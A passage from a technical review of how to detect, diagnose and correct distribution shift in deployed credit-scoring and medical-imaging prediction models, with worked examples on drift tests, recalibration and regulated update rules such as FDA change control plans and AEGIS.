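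| Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance | Largest gap between the running totals of the shares | 0.15 | Needs bands with a natural order |
| Effect size | Sum of the changes, each multiplied by √(q / (1 − q)) | 0.19 | The right cut-off is unclear |
| Overlap | Sum of the smaller share in each band | 0.85 | No agreed cut-off |

The overlap is the easiest to explain to managers, because an overlap of 0.85 means that 85% of the two distributions coincide. Another alternative, the population accuracy index, measures how much less precise the model's predictions have become because of the new inputs. The review shows that this index can miss an extreme change. If an input's values were −2, 1 and 1 at development and are now 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, the index is 0.86, well within the stable range, although the two sets share no values.

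The review also tested the PSI on simulated scorecards with ten inputs and 10,000 customers. In one simulation, the distributions of six inputs each shifted by five percentage points, and the average probability of default rose from 9.92% to 10.67%. The PSI stayed below 0.03 for all six. The only input above the cut-off was the outstanding balance. Its distribution had not changed, but a few customers had fallen into a band that was empty at development, which made its PSI infinite.

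It was not necessarily a mistake to say nothing about the six inputs, because a scorecard that was accurate for every set of input values would have predicted the 75 extra defaults per 10,000 customers. None of the measures in the review shows how a change in the inputs affects the predictions, or whether the change comes from a new kind of customer or a new way of recording the same customers.

In another simulation, customers had fewer credit enquiries, which lowered their predicted risk, and more credit cards with other lenders, which raised it. The average predicted risk hardly moved, so a bank that watched only that average would have missed both changes.

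### Comparing whole records

A lender that calculates the PSI separately for each input can miss a change in how the inputs combine. In the earlier example, the PSI is zero for both age and sex because the development data and the intended population matched on each, but the two had different shares of women under 40.

The lender can detect such a change by training a classifier to tell old records from new ones. The lender labels the development records "old" and the recent ones "new", trains the classifier on some of each, and tests it on the rest. If the two groups have the same distribution, the classifier's AUC will be close to 0.5. In the example, a decision tree that uses age and sex together would reach an AUC of 0.65.

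*An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes a monitor for a model that checks the position of feeding tubes on chest X-rays. The monitor combines a random forest, which averages many decision trees, with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. It raised a clear alarm when the X-rays came from another manufacturer's machines, or from patients younger or older than those in the training data. The alarm was weaker when they came from the emergency department. Each alarm coincided with a drop in the model's AUC.

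Images contain too many pixels to compare one by one. Researchers usually pass each image through a neural network that reduces it to a list of numbers, called features, and compare the features with a test called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The test starts from a measure of how similar two images' features are:

MMD² = average similarity among old images + average similarity among new images − 2 × average similarity between old and new images.

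The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²) is near zero if the old and new images are very similar. To test whether a larger value could be due to chance, researchers pool all the images, shuffle them into two random groups and recalculate MMD², perhaps 999 times. If ten of the 999 shuffles give a value at least as large as the original, the p-value is (10 + 1) / (999 + 1), or about 0.01.

These methods need a batch of new cases, but a one-class support vector machine can check each patient individually. It learns a boundary around the development data and flags any new record outside it. Jones and Farrow (2025) proposed this method in *One-class support vector machines for detecting population drift*. They trained a model on 569 records of breast tumours, plus synthetic records to balance benign and malignant cases.

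Drift was simulated by taking the records with the smallest and largest average cell radius, moving each 0.4 standard deviations further out, and adding random noise to create 10,000 drifted records at each of three noise levels. The method missed 27 of the 10,000 records at the lowest noise level, 486 at the middle and 851 at the highest.

The method has not been tested on real drift, and the simulated drift was easy to detect because it started beyond the most extreme patients in the data. Drift more often means that a familiar kind of person becomes more common. When a lender's share of applicants under 30 rises from 20% to 35%, each new applicant may closely resemble someone in the development data, so the method would flag almost nobody. It is better suited to warning staff about an unusual patient than to detecting a change in the population's makeup. Jones and Farrow don't report how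 often it flags new patients when there has been no drift.

### Identifying the kind of shift

The method mentioned earlier for distinguishing a change in the images from a change in prevalence comes from Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*. It uses old images with known diagnoses and new images without any:

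1. Compare the old and new scores with Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, and the old and new image features with MMD. Stop if neither differs significantly.
2. Estimate how common the disease is among the new patients from the model's scores.
3. Resample the old images so that the disease is equally common in them.
4. Compare the features again. If the difference has disappeared, prevalence shift explains it.
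5. If the features still differ, the images themselves have changed. Compare the scores again too. If they differed before the resampling but no longer do, the prevalence has changed as well.

Step 2 may seem impossible without diagnoses, but a simple version takes one equation. Suppose that a model flags 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, and now flags 31% of all patients. If p is the share who are sick, then

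0.80p + 0.10(1 − p) = 0.31,

which gives p = 30%. Roschewitz and colleagues use a more elaborate method, but it also assumes that sick patients' images look the same as before. If a software update caused the extra flags, the estimate of 30% is wrong, and the features should still differ after the resampling. That remaining difference is what reveals the update.

The method needs both comparisons because each is good at detecting different changes. With 1,000 chest X-rays, comparing features detected all the simulated changes in scanner and in the share of women, but only 65% of the changes in prevalence. Comparing scores works best for changes in prevalence but can miss most of the others. In an earlier version of the paper, Roschewitz and colleagues found that comparing scores detected only 25% of scanner changes in 250 mammography examinations, while nearly all the feature comparisons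 detected at least 80%. Comparing scores also detected fewer than 5% of changes in the share of women in chest X-rays.

The choice of features also affects how well monitoring detects change, because a network trained to find pneumonia learns to ignore much of what distinguishes one scanner from another. The best features for detecting subtle changes came from networks trained to summarise images without labels. One trained only on everyday photographs sometimes did better than one trained on medical images.

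Roschewitz and colleagues report that the full method correctly identified prevalence shifts 91% of the time with 500 images. Mixed shifts were harder to identify, and in the earlier version the success rate was 85% with 1,000 images. The researchers created all the shifts by resampling real images, and some were very large, such as a rise in pneumonia from 4% to 20%. Identifying smaller changes would take more images. The method also has to assign every change it detects to prevalence, image characteristics or both, so it cannot identify concept shift.

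### Alarms over harmless changes

A hospital that checks 20 unchanged and unrelated model inputs every month at the usual 5% significance level will have at least one false alarm in 64% of months. It can reduce false alarms by testing each input at a level of 0.25%, but it will then take longer to notice real changes.

Even a correct alarm may not matter. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, constructed changes that could not possibly affect a model's predictions. They used two public chest X-ray models, each of which reduces an image to 1,024 features, h, and then calculates its outputs, z, by a fixed formula:

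z = Wh + b,

where W is a table of weights and b a list of constants. Any change δ for which Wδ = 0 leaves the outputs as they were. For the five diseases in the study, the features can move in 1,019 independent directions without affecting any prediction. Badea and colleagues moved the features in such directions, using a stricter version that preserved all the model's outputs and not only those five. A monitor that compared features raised an alarm in all six tests, while one that compared outputs raised none.

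The researchers also altered real X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. The researchers measured harm with the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes. The best predictor of a worse Brier score was how far the average predicted probability had moved, while the feature comparisons did no better than guessing the average harm every time. But a feature comparison best predicted a fall in the AUC, so the right monitor depends on which kind of harm matters. Neither model ranked patients well enough on these X-rays to meet the researchers' own entry criterion. Blurring an image by computer also only imitates the effect of a new scanner.

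Real hospital data also show that patient data can change with little measured effect on a model's performance. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital system between 2016 and 2020. Each test compared 500 images from one month with 500 from about two months earlier. A monitor that combined image features with the model's outputs detected the start and end of the first COVID-19 wave, though with a delay, but the model's average AUC for 14 findings hardly changed.

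This doesn't show that the pandemic was harmless to the model. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, and a program extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' reports, so the pandemic may have changed those reports too. An average over 14 findings can also hide a problem with one of them. When Kore and colleagues increased the share of patients from one hospital site, average measures changed by less than 3%, but results for individual findings changed more.

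The monitor's sensitivity depended heavily on the number of images and on which patients were added. With 4,000 images in each group, it raised an alarm once 5% were replaced with images of patients aged 18 to 35, but patients over 65 had to replace 30%. Part of the reason may be that the 5% replacement nearly doubled the share of young patients, from 6% to about 11%, while older patients were already a majority. But an increase in inpatients was easier to detect than an increase in outpatients, even though outpatients were less common. Kore and colleagues could not explain these differences.

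The monitor needed 4,000 images, with 40% of them replaced, to detect an increase in the proportion of men. With 500 images, it never came close to raising an alarm. A small clinic could take months to collect 4,000 X-rays, and by then a harmful change would have affected thousands of patients.

A hospital that compares each month's data only with a recent month's can miss slow drift, because no month differs much from the last. It should keep the development data as a second, fixed reference.

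### Silence over harmful changes

A monitor without outcomes can't rule out concept shift, however many cases it has. It uses only the inputs X and the scores, which a fixed model calculates from X, so everything it measures depends only on P(X). In a pure concept shift, P(Y | X) changes but P(X) does not, so the probability of an alarm stays at the test's false-alarm rate, for example 5%.

Suppose the lender in the first scorecard example accepts 200 applicants, half with a score of 10% and half with a score of 40%, just as in the development data. The economy has weakened, and the two groups' true default rates are now 20% and 60%. The lender expects 50 defaults and gets 80. The PSI is zero for every input and for the score, and a classifier can't distinguish the new applicants from the old.

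Concept shift often comes with some change in the inputs. A recession, for example, may bring in more applicants with recent missed payments, which would raise the PSI. But the inputs may change late. The review warns that scorecards for collecting overdue debts can appear stable while inflation or higher interest rates are already making it harder for people to pay. An alarm is therefore a reason to look for concept shift, but the lack of an alarm is not evidence against it.

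### Estimating accuracy before the outcomes arrive

Several methods go beyond detecting change and estimate how accurate the model currently is. The simplest uses the model's own probabilities. Suppose that a model classifies patients as ill if their predicted risk is above 50%. This month, 800 patients have a predicted risk of 10% and 200 have one of 80%. If those risks are right, the model will be wrong about 80 of the 800 and 40 of the 200, an error rate of 12%. Next month, 500 patients have a predicted risk of 10%, 300 have one of 40%, and 200 have one of 80%. The expected number of errors is

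500 × 10% + 300 × 40% + 200 × 20% = 210,

so the hospital can expect an error rate of 21% without waiting for a single diagnosis.

An estimate based on predicted risks is reliable only if those risks still match the outcome rates, and the hospital is often trying to find out whether they do. When a software update raised Mia's scores in Aberdeen, an estimate based on the scores would have wrongly indicated that more women had cancer. Other methods rely on different assumptions.

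| Method | Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Average the model's own probabilities of error | Predicted risks still match outcome rates | Defaults rise at every score |
| Reweight old cases with known outcomes | People with the same inputs have the same outcome rate as before, and every kind of new case is among the old ones | A lender gets its first student applicants |
| Count how often two models disagree | The models make different mistakes | Both have learned to recognise a chest drain instead of a collapsed lung |
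| Train a second model to predict the first one's errors | Errors still occur in the same kinds of cases | An update makes a previously easy kind of image hard |

Badea and colleagues describe two general ways these methods can fail. A shift can change the quantity the estimate is based on but not the number of errors, or the reverse. They tried a version of the last method in the table, in which a second model predicted the error on each X-ray, but they call that model weak and warn against treating the result as a full test.

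The recession example shows the second kind of failure. The lender's inputs and scores have not changed, so the average predicted risk and a reweighting of the old loans both still imply 50 defaults. As with reject inference, the lender has to make an assumption about the missing outcomes or collect new evidence.

Hospitals can often get new evidence by paying experts to diagnose a random sample of cases. If the sample has 400 cases and the model's error rate is 10%, the margin of error is about three percentage points. Kore and colleagues suggest using drift alarms to decide when to pay for these diagnoses. That saves money, but a hospital that checks only after an alarm can miss a concept shift that doesn't trigger one, so it should also check a smaller sample at regular intervals.

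The sample used to monitor a model has to reflect the current population. Suppose a model is wrong about 8% of men and 20% of women, and a hospital checks 90 men and 10 women each month because its patients were once 90% men. It expects to find an error rate of 9.2%. If 90% of its patients are now women, the true error rate is 18.8%, but the monthly check still gives 9.2%. Counting patients by sex would show that the check needs updating, which is a good reason to monitor inputs even when outcomes are available.

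### Who does the monitoring

Banks routinely check stability. According to the review, a typical South African bank may score more than 10,000 applicants a month for a new product, and large lenders often rescore millions of existing customers every month to calculate provisions. Few hospitals have that much data for a single model, or staff whose job is to analyse it.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), collects reasons why monitoring is difficult. It draws on a review of 87 papers and on three workshops that NIST held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The report focuses on generative AI, such as chatbots, but describes its concepts as relevant to other kinds of machine learning.

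Several of the barriers apply directly to prediction models. Organisations struggle to detect drift and falling performance, and high-quality outcome data are often late, expensive or missing. Many have no agreed baseline, or no threshold for acting on a deviation. Tracking performance for long enough to see slow changes takes extra work. Organisations also lack trusted standards for choosing methods, and qualified staff are hard to find. Some do not monitor at all because of the cost. One participant said it was unclear what anyone planned to do once an anomaly was detected.

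The list draws on the opinions of people who chose to attend and on passages from selected papers, so it can't show how common each problem is. NIST also doesn't recommend particular tests or cut-offs. A hospital can use the list to check its own plans, for example by writing down before launch who will respond to an alarm and how quickly.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 1,600 medical devices that use AI. On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026), a nonprofit that tests medical devices, announced an FDA contract to build a system to monitor how these devices perform in hospitals. ECRI will analyse 12 months of performance data from hospitals across the country, publish the results in an online tool, and test some devices itself. It is recruiting hospitals until March 2027. If the 12 months begin only after that, the full results can't appear before spring 2028.

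Pooling data from many hospitals could solve problems that a single hospital can't. If a device's performance falls at every site with the same scanner software, the software is a likely cause. Rare outcomes also add up faster across sites. The announcement doesn't say how many hospitals or devices the project will cover, or how it will establish the correct diagnosis for each patient.

The hospitals that join may also be a selected sample. Those with good records and spare staff are more likely to take part, and they may be the quickest to notice and fix a failing device. If so, the dashboards will make the devices look safer than they are at other hospitals. ECRI could reduce this bias by recruiting small and poorly resourced hospitals and helping them collect the data.

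## Finding the cause of a fall in performance and choosing a correction

Suppose a lender learns its applicants' outcomes and finds that its model's error rate is 21%, not the 13% expected from its tests. Younger applicants now make up half of the total, compared with a fifth in the development data. The error rate has also risen within each age group, from 10% to 12% for older applicants and from 25% to 30% for younger ones. The lender needs to know how much of the overall rise comes from the new age mix and how much from worse predictions within each group, because it would correct them in different ways.

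### Dividing the rise between two causes

Changing the mix first and keeping the old error rates gives the 17.5% from the earlier example. On this calculation, the mix accounts for 4.5 of the eight percentage points, and worse predictions account for the other 3.5. If the lender instead changes the error rates first and keeps the old mix, it gets

0.80 × 12% + 0.20 × 30% = 15.6%.

Worse predictions now account for 2.6 points and the mix for 5.4.

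The order matters because each change increases the effect of the other. The younger share rose by 30 points while the gap between the groups' error rates widened from 15 to 18 points, so 0.30 × 3 = 0.9 points of the rise in the overall error rate occurred only because both changes happened. The calculation attributes all 0.9 points to whichever change comes second.

A common solution is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. It averages each cause's contribution over every order in which the causes could be introduced, which gives 4.95 points for the mix and 3.05 for worse predictions. *What is Different Between These Datasets?* (2024) cites a 2023 method by Zhang and colleagues that uses Shapley values to attribute changes in a model's performance to distribution shifts. The shares always add up to the total, but splitting the 0.9 equally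 is a convention rather than a fact about the lender's business. The number of orders grows quickly, from two with two causes to 120 with five.

The lender can't choose how old its applicants are, so it often wants to know only how much its overall error rate would fall if the error rates returned to 10% and 25% with its current applicants. That question settles the order, and the answer is 21% − 17.5% = 3.5 points.

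Chance can also produce a difference of this size. If the lender has 1,000 records from each period, the 95% margin of error on the 3.5-point difference is about four points, so the predictions may not have become worse. With 10,000 records from each period, the margin is 1.3 points.

Faults in the software around the model are worth ruling out early because they are easy to fix. Ong, Struyven and colleagues (2026), in *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence*, show one eye scan exported in three file formats. The pixels differed slightly between formats, so a model that outlines parts of the eye was correct on one version, outlined the retina as separate pieces on another, and missed a membrane on the third. A hospital could fix this problem by changing the export setting instead of replacing the model.

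### Comparing only the people found in both populations

Real models have dozens of inputs, and some combinations of them occur in only one of the two populations. A lender with its first student applicants can't say whether students default more than they used to. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, therefore compare error rates only where the populations overlap. They define a shared population in which the share of each kind of person x is proportional to

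p(x) × q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)],

where p(x) is that kind's share of the development data and q(x) its share of the deployment population. Anyone rare in either group is rare in the shared one.

In the lending example, the shared population is 68% older and 32% younger. Its error rate would be 14.76% at the old rates and 17.71% at the new ones, so the rise has three parts:

old mix to shared mix, at the old error rates: 14.76 − 13 = 1.76

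worse predictions in the shared population: 17.71 − 14.76 = 2.95

shared mix to new mix, at the new error rates: 21 − 17.71 = 3.29

The first part of the fall is large when familiar but difficult cases have become more common, and reweighting the old records may then help. The second part is large when the outcome rate has changed among similar people, so the developers need recent outcomes or a new input. The third part is large when the model does badly on people who were rare or absent in the development data, and the developers then need to gather records of such people. Cai and colleagues admit that the division between the first and third parts is somewhat arbitrary.

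When a model has many inputs, analysts can't list every kind of person, so they train a classifier to tell old records from new ones. Records the classifier can't place with confidence get the most weight in the shared population.

They tested the method on US census data by predicting who had a job, after creating three problems whose causes they knew.

| Problem | Main cause found | Correction | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
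|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development data only on people aged up to 25 | People the model had rarely or never met | New records of all ages | 66% | 73% |
| Too many people aged up to 25 | Change in the mix | Reweighting | 69% | 80% |
| No data on education, and a move from West Virginia to Maryland | Different employment rates among people with the same inputs | Education added to the inputs | 61% | 70% |

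The third problem also comes from an omitted predictor, education. People in Maryland tend to be more educated, so they were more likely to have a job than people in West Virginia with the same recorded inputs. The researchers corrected for this using only data from West Virginia, which is often cheaper than collecting enough records in Maryland to fit a new model. For each problem, they report only the correction that matched the diagnosis, so their results don't show how much worse the predictions would have been with the wrong correction.

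### How often the relationship itself has changed

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied this method to census and traffic data in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. (They are not the Liu, Wang and Altman who proposed the bound on selection bias.) They moved models between places, such as from California to Puerto Rico, and found 169 pairs in which accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points. Concept shift accounted for more than half of the fall in 87% of these pairs, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as 80%.

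Applying either percentage to a scorecard that has aged would be a mistake, because nearly all the comparisons were between places. The one comparison over time, from 2010 to 2017, showed the opposite pattern, with concept shift accounting for only 13% of a 6.4-point fall in accuracy. The researchers also counted only pairs with large falls.

Some researchers suspect that missing inputs cause most of the concept shift in tabular data, and one of their cases supports this. A model trained on Californians to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 was correct for 81.7% of people in California but only 71.4% in Puerto Rico. When the researchers added answers to a census question on how well people speak English as an input, the fall shrank from 10.3 percentage points to 2.1.

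An analyst can look for where the relationship between the predictors and the outcome differs between two places by fitting a model to each place and then a small decision tree that predicts where the two models disagree. In one study, the disagreement was greatest among college-educated people who worked full-time in fields such as management, finance and law. A developer with money for only a few hundred new records could collect them from that group instead of at random.

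Liu and colleagues expect less concept shift in images because people usually assign the label by looking at the image. That argument doesn't apply to medical images labeled from a biopsy or the patient's later outcome. It also doesn't rule out concept shift from a scanner update that changes what a given pattern of pixels means.

### Matching the correction to the cause

A drop in accuracy does not show what caused it, as Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026) explain for an expert group at the UK's medical devices regulator in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*. Covariate and prevalence shift can lower the same performance figures as concept shift. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) offers a formal test for each kind of change on a common scale, so developers can compare them, but the largest change may not be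 the one that lowered performance.

The label given to a type of drift is not enough to choose a correction. Rotalinti and colleagues classify both the software update in Aberdeen and the arrival of vaccines, which COVID-19 models had no input for, as covariate drift. Reweighting is the standard correction for covariate shift, but it would not have helped in either case, because the old data contained no images from the new software and no vaccinated patients.

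| Finding | Correction | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A kind of person is missing from the development data | Gather records of them and refit, and don't use the model on them until then | Outcomes for that group |
| The mix has changed, and the model fits familiar groups badly | Reweight the old records and refit | Enough overlap between old and new |
| Scores moved when equipment changed, but the ranking is sound | Set a new threshold | Recent cases from that equipment |
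| The outcome is rarer or more common, with the same inputs typical of each outcome | Prevalence correction | The new outcome rate |
| Risks are too high, too low or too extreme, but the ranking is sound | Recalibrate | Recent outcomes across the range of scores |
| The same inputs now mean a different risk for some people | Refit, or add the missing input | Many recent outcomes, or a new source of facts |
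| Nobody can find the cause, and the errors do harm | Restrict the model's use or withdraw it | Another way to make the decision |

Ong and colleagues, who had to adapt two eye-scan models, argue instead that the extent and nature of the performance loss should guide the choice of strategy more than the source of the shift. This is reasonable advice on how much effort to make, since a small loss of accuracy rarely justifies a new model. But even a simple correction can do more harm than no correction if it is based on the wrong cause, as the prevalence correction shows.

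### Correcting for a new prevalence

A model predicts a 20% risk of disease for a patient, and 10% of patients in its development data had the disease. At the clinic that now uses the model, only 5% have it. If the inputs typical of sick and healthy patients are the same in both places, the clinic multiplies the patient's odds by the ratio of the new overall odds to the old:

old odds for the patient: 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25

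ratio: (0.05 / 0.95) / (0.10 / 0.90) = 0.474

new odds: 0.25 × 0.474 = 0.118

new risk: 0.118 / 1.118 = 10.6%

The clinic needs no new diagnoses for individual patients if it knows the 5% prevalence from another source, such as a disease register. It does need a reason to believe that only the prevalence has changed.

Suppose instead that a new treatment produced the 5% rate. Among 1,000 patients, the model had correctly given 400 a risk of 20% and 600 a risk of 3.3%, which implies 80 + 20 = 100 cases. Only the 400 higher-risk patients receive the treatment, which cuts their cases from 80 to 30. The overall rate is again 5%, but the cause is concept shift.

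| Patients | Original prediction | After prevalence correction | True risk now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 at high risk | 20% | 10.6% | 7.5% |
| 600 at low risk | 3.3% | 1.6% | 3.3% |

The corrected model predicts 52 cases in total, close to the true 50, so its average predicted risk is nearly right. But the correction halved the predicted risk of 600 patients whose actual risk had not changed. If doctors order a test for anyone with a predicted risk above 3%, those 600 patients would no longer be tested, although 20 of them have the disease.

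Covariate shift can mislead in the same way. In the earlier scorecard example, the lender's mostly safe applicants defaulted at a rate of 13%, compared with 25% in the development data, but the predicted risks were still accurate. If the lender saw only the lower default rate and applied the prevalence correction, it would change risks of 10% and 40% to 5% and 23%. It would then expect 13 defaults among 200 applicants, when 26 would occur.

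Comparing outcomes by score band can distinguish these cases. Under prevalence shift, the odds change by the same factor in every band. In the treatment example, the odds fall to about a third in the high-risk band and stay the same in the low-risk band. With the safe applicants, they don't change in either band.

### Recalibrating or refitting

Recalibration uses recent outcomes to find the two numbers a and b that best correct the model's predictions:

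log-odds of corrected risk = a + b × log-odds of predicted risk.

Changing a moves every risk up or down, and changing b spreads the risks out or draws them together. The prevalence correction is recalibration with b set to 1 and a set to the logarithm of the ratio of odds, here −0.75. Since recalibration estimates both numbers from outcomes, it doesn't depend on the cause of the change. It would fully correct the risks in the treatment example, with b at about 0.43 and a at about −1.9.

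Recalibration fails when patients with the same score no longer have the same risk. Suppose the new treatment works only for patients under 65, who are half of the 400. Their risk falls to 5%, while the older half stays at 20%. Recalibration would give all 400 a risk of 12.5%, which is too high for the younger half and too low for the older half. The developers have to refit the model so that it can weight age differently now that the treatment exists, and they need enough recent cases in both age groups to estimate the difference.

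Refitting every weight in a model takes far more data than estimating the two numbers needed to recalibrate its scores. If there are too few cases, the refitted model can be less accurate than the old model with recalibrated scores. A sensible team tries recalibration first and checks it on recent outcomes, both overall and for each group.

Labels are often the main expense in training image models. Ong and colleagues describe a way to retrain without paying for new labels, which they applied to a ten-year-old model that failed on scans from other devices. They used the old model to label the new device's scans, then trained a second model on those labels, distorting the images during training to make the model less sensitive to differences between devices. The results on an example scan were accurate after retraining. But the method resembles labelling rejected loan applicants by the model's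 own score, and the second model will learn any mistake the old model makes on every new scan.

### Can robust training make these corrections unnecessary?

Researchers have long hoped to train a model once and have it keep working when the population changes. Distributionally robust optimisation trains the model to do well on whichever of many possible populations it handles worst. Domain-adversarial training learns features that look the same in the old and new data. Causal methods keep only the inputs that cause the outcome, in the hope that those relationships hold in every population.

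Concept shift limits all of these corrections. If people with the same recorded inputs default at 5% in one region and 15% in another, no single prediction can be right in both regions.

Methods for handling distribution shift have mostly given disappointing results. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) noted that research on distribution shift had paid little attention to tables of the kind used in credit scoring and medicine. Liu and colleagues compared 22 methods on seven shifts in such tables, in more than 86,000 configurations. No method was consistently best. The robust methods were sensitive to their settings, and methods designed for fairness or for unbalanced data did about as well as ordinary boosted trees.

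They also found that when concept shift dominated, a model's accuracy in the old population was a poor guide to its accuracy in the new one. Accuracy in the old population explained only 19% of the variation in accuracy in the new one between California and Puerto Rico, compared with 84% in a comparison they had built around covariate shift. A developer who chooses the most accurate model on held-out data from the old population may therefore choose the wrong one for the new population.

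Cai and colleagues studied why domain-adversarial training had not improved a model that identifies land use from satellite images. The method reduced the loss from images with unfamiliar features, as intended, but the loss from a changed relationship between features and land use grew. Overall, the model did no better than with ordinary training. In the earlier lending example, domain-adversarial training would remove information that distinguishes new applicants from previous ones. That could include age, and without it the model could miss the difference in risk between younger and older applicants.

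Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, tested causal inputs on 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. In every task, models with all the available inputs were more accurate than models with only the causal ones, in both the original population and the new one. An input that doesn't cause the outcome can still carry information about unrecorded causes. Causal reasoning can still help with diagnosis, where the aim is to find what changed rather than to choose which inputs to keep.

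Ong and colleagues (2026) cite a study in which models that learned continually did better across settings than models updated occasionally, and both did better than the original locked model. They argue that academic medicine rewards new models and neglects the upkeep of existing ones. They also list questions that nobody has answered well, including how few new scans an update needs and how much damage should trigger one.

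### How an update can make a model worse

A model's decisions affect the records that its developers use to update it, so updates can correct underestimates of risk while leaving overestimates in place. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 20%, and its scorecard is wrong about two groups. The first group has a predicted risk of 10% and a true risk of 25%. The lender accepts its members, sees the defaults and corrects the score at the next update. The second group has a predicted risk of 25% and a true risk of 10%. The lender refuses all of them, so it has no outcomes that would show the error, which can persist through any number of updates. Approving a small random sample of applicants regardless of their scores would reveal it.

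In hospitals, successful treatment makes correct predictions look too high, as described earlier. If the records show who received the treatment, and a trial has shown that it halves the risk, the team can divide an observed risk of 20% among treated patients by 0.5 to estimate their untreated risk as 40%.

*Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial designs, describes another source of suitable data. In the review's example, researchers find signs during a trial that a sepsis algorithm harms one group of patients, so they stop using it for that group but continue with the others. They retrain it on the records they collect during the halt and then bring it back. Although the example doesn't mention it, these records have the advantage of showing outcomes under ordinary care, without the algorithm's influence. The halt may have to be long if the group is small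 or the outcome is rare.

An update can also improve a model's average accuracy while making it less accurate for some people. Suppose the lender refits its model and the error rate falls from 12% to 7% for older applicants but rises from 30% to 33% for younger ones. The overall rate falls from 21% to 20%, so a lender that looks only at that figure will release the new version.

Neural networks are prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new cases erases what they had learned about old ones. Ong and colleagues faced this risk with a model that outlined blood vessels at the back of healthy eyes but failed on eyes with macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. They retrained it on scans of diseased eyes, and in the example they show, the new outlines closely match an expert's. They still had to ask how to train the model on diseased eyes without losing accuracy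 on healthy ones.

### Agreeing on the rules before the update

Manufacturers usually lock medical AI when it goes on sale, and a later change may need a new regulatory submission. The FDA's predetermined change control plans, set out in final guidance in August 2025, let a manufacturer get approval for certain future changes in advance. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) explains that a plan describes the changes, gives a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their impact. Changes within the plan then need no further submission.

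For a mammography system, a plan might allow a new threshold for each version of the scanner software if the manufacturer tests it on a set number of cancers and it keeps recalls and missed cases within agreed limits. Hospitals could then avoid using a wrong threshold while they wait for approval. A plan can't cover a change that nobody foresaw, and the guidance doesn't include specific limits for every product.

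The rules are less certain in Europe. Under the AI Act, providers can avoid a new conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the rules, for some changes that they document in advance. But manufacturers must also satisfy the Medical Devices Regulation, which does not provide for an equivalent plan.

Afdideh and colleagues published AEGIS on 13 October 2026 as a way to turn such plans into explicit rules. After each round of retraining, the rules are used to decide separately whether the new version is fit for use and whether the version already in use is still safe.

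The system keeps three sets of data. Developers fit the model to a growing training set. The second set is a fixed test set that they never train on. The third is the latest batch of cases, which they check for change and then, after expert review, add to the training set.

For a model that detects sepsis, the rules work in this order:

1. Reject the new version if it finds less than 65% of sepsis cases in the fixed test.
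2. Send it to clinicians for review if it is only just above that floor, or more than 1.5 percentage points below the original model.
3. Approve it with extra monitoring if the inputs have drifted moderately.
4. Otherwise, approve it.

A separate alarm goes off if the version in use does badly on the latest batch or if the inputs have drifted severely. The drift score, which runs from 0 to 1, is based on a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of each input. The researchers tested the rules on real intensive care records, but from round 6 on they arranged the data to produce different decisions.

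| Round | Latest data | Sepsis cases found | Others wrongly flagged | Drift score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Same hospital | 72–75% | 7% | 0 | Approve |
| 6 | Another hospital | 81% | 12% | 0.41 | Approve with monitoring |
| 7 | Training data contaminated | 70.2% | 5% | 0 | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 patients with distorted values | 69.7% | 4% | 1.00 | Approve, with alarm |
| 9 | Clean data | 82% | 14% | 0.03 | Approve |
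| 10 | 25,000 corrupted records | 43% | 0.1% | 1.00 | Reject, with alarm |

Separating the two questions is useful, because a hospital with a failing model and no acceptable replacement has a more urgent problem than one that can switch to a new version. But some of the decisions look odd. The round 8 version found slightly fewer cases than the round 7 version, yet round 8's was approved and round 7's went to review. Afdideh and colleagues acknowledge that simpler rules without the alarm would have sent both to review. They argue that danger from the old version strengthens the case for releasing the new one. That holds if the new version is better on the patients now arriving, which a fixed test of earlier patients can't establish.

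In round 9, the rules approved an update in which false alarms rose from 4% to 14% of patients without sepsis, because they tolerate up to 40%. The researchers also describe as small the differences between age groups or sexes in the share of cases found, which were up to 12 percentage points. That could mean 12 more missed cases per 100 septic patients in one group than in another. The researchers stress that all their thresholds are illustrative and that a manufacturer would have to derive its own from a risk analysis.

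The drift score uses only inputs, so it can't detect concept shift, although the check on the latest batch may detect it once diagnoses are available. The score also needs large batches. When the researchers compared patients from two real hospitals, the score reached the threshold for extra monitoring 0% of the time with 100 patients, 11% with 200 and 100% with 500. It raised no false alarms when both groups came from the same hospital.

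The second test used a model that outlines brain tumours on MRI scans, taken before surgery in some patients and after treatment in others. The score measures overlap with an expert's outline, and 1 is perfect. As retraining went on, the score on each new batch rose from 0.892 in round 7 to 0.931 in round 11, but the score on the fixed test fell from 0.742 in round 7 to 0.698 in round 12. The rules rejected every version after round 7.

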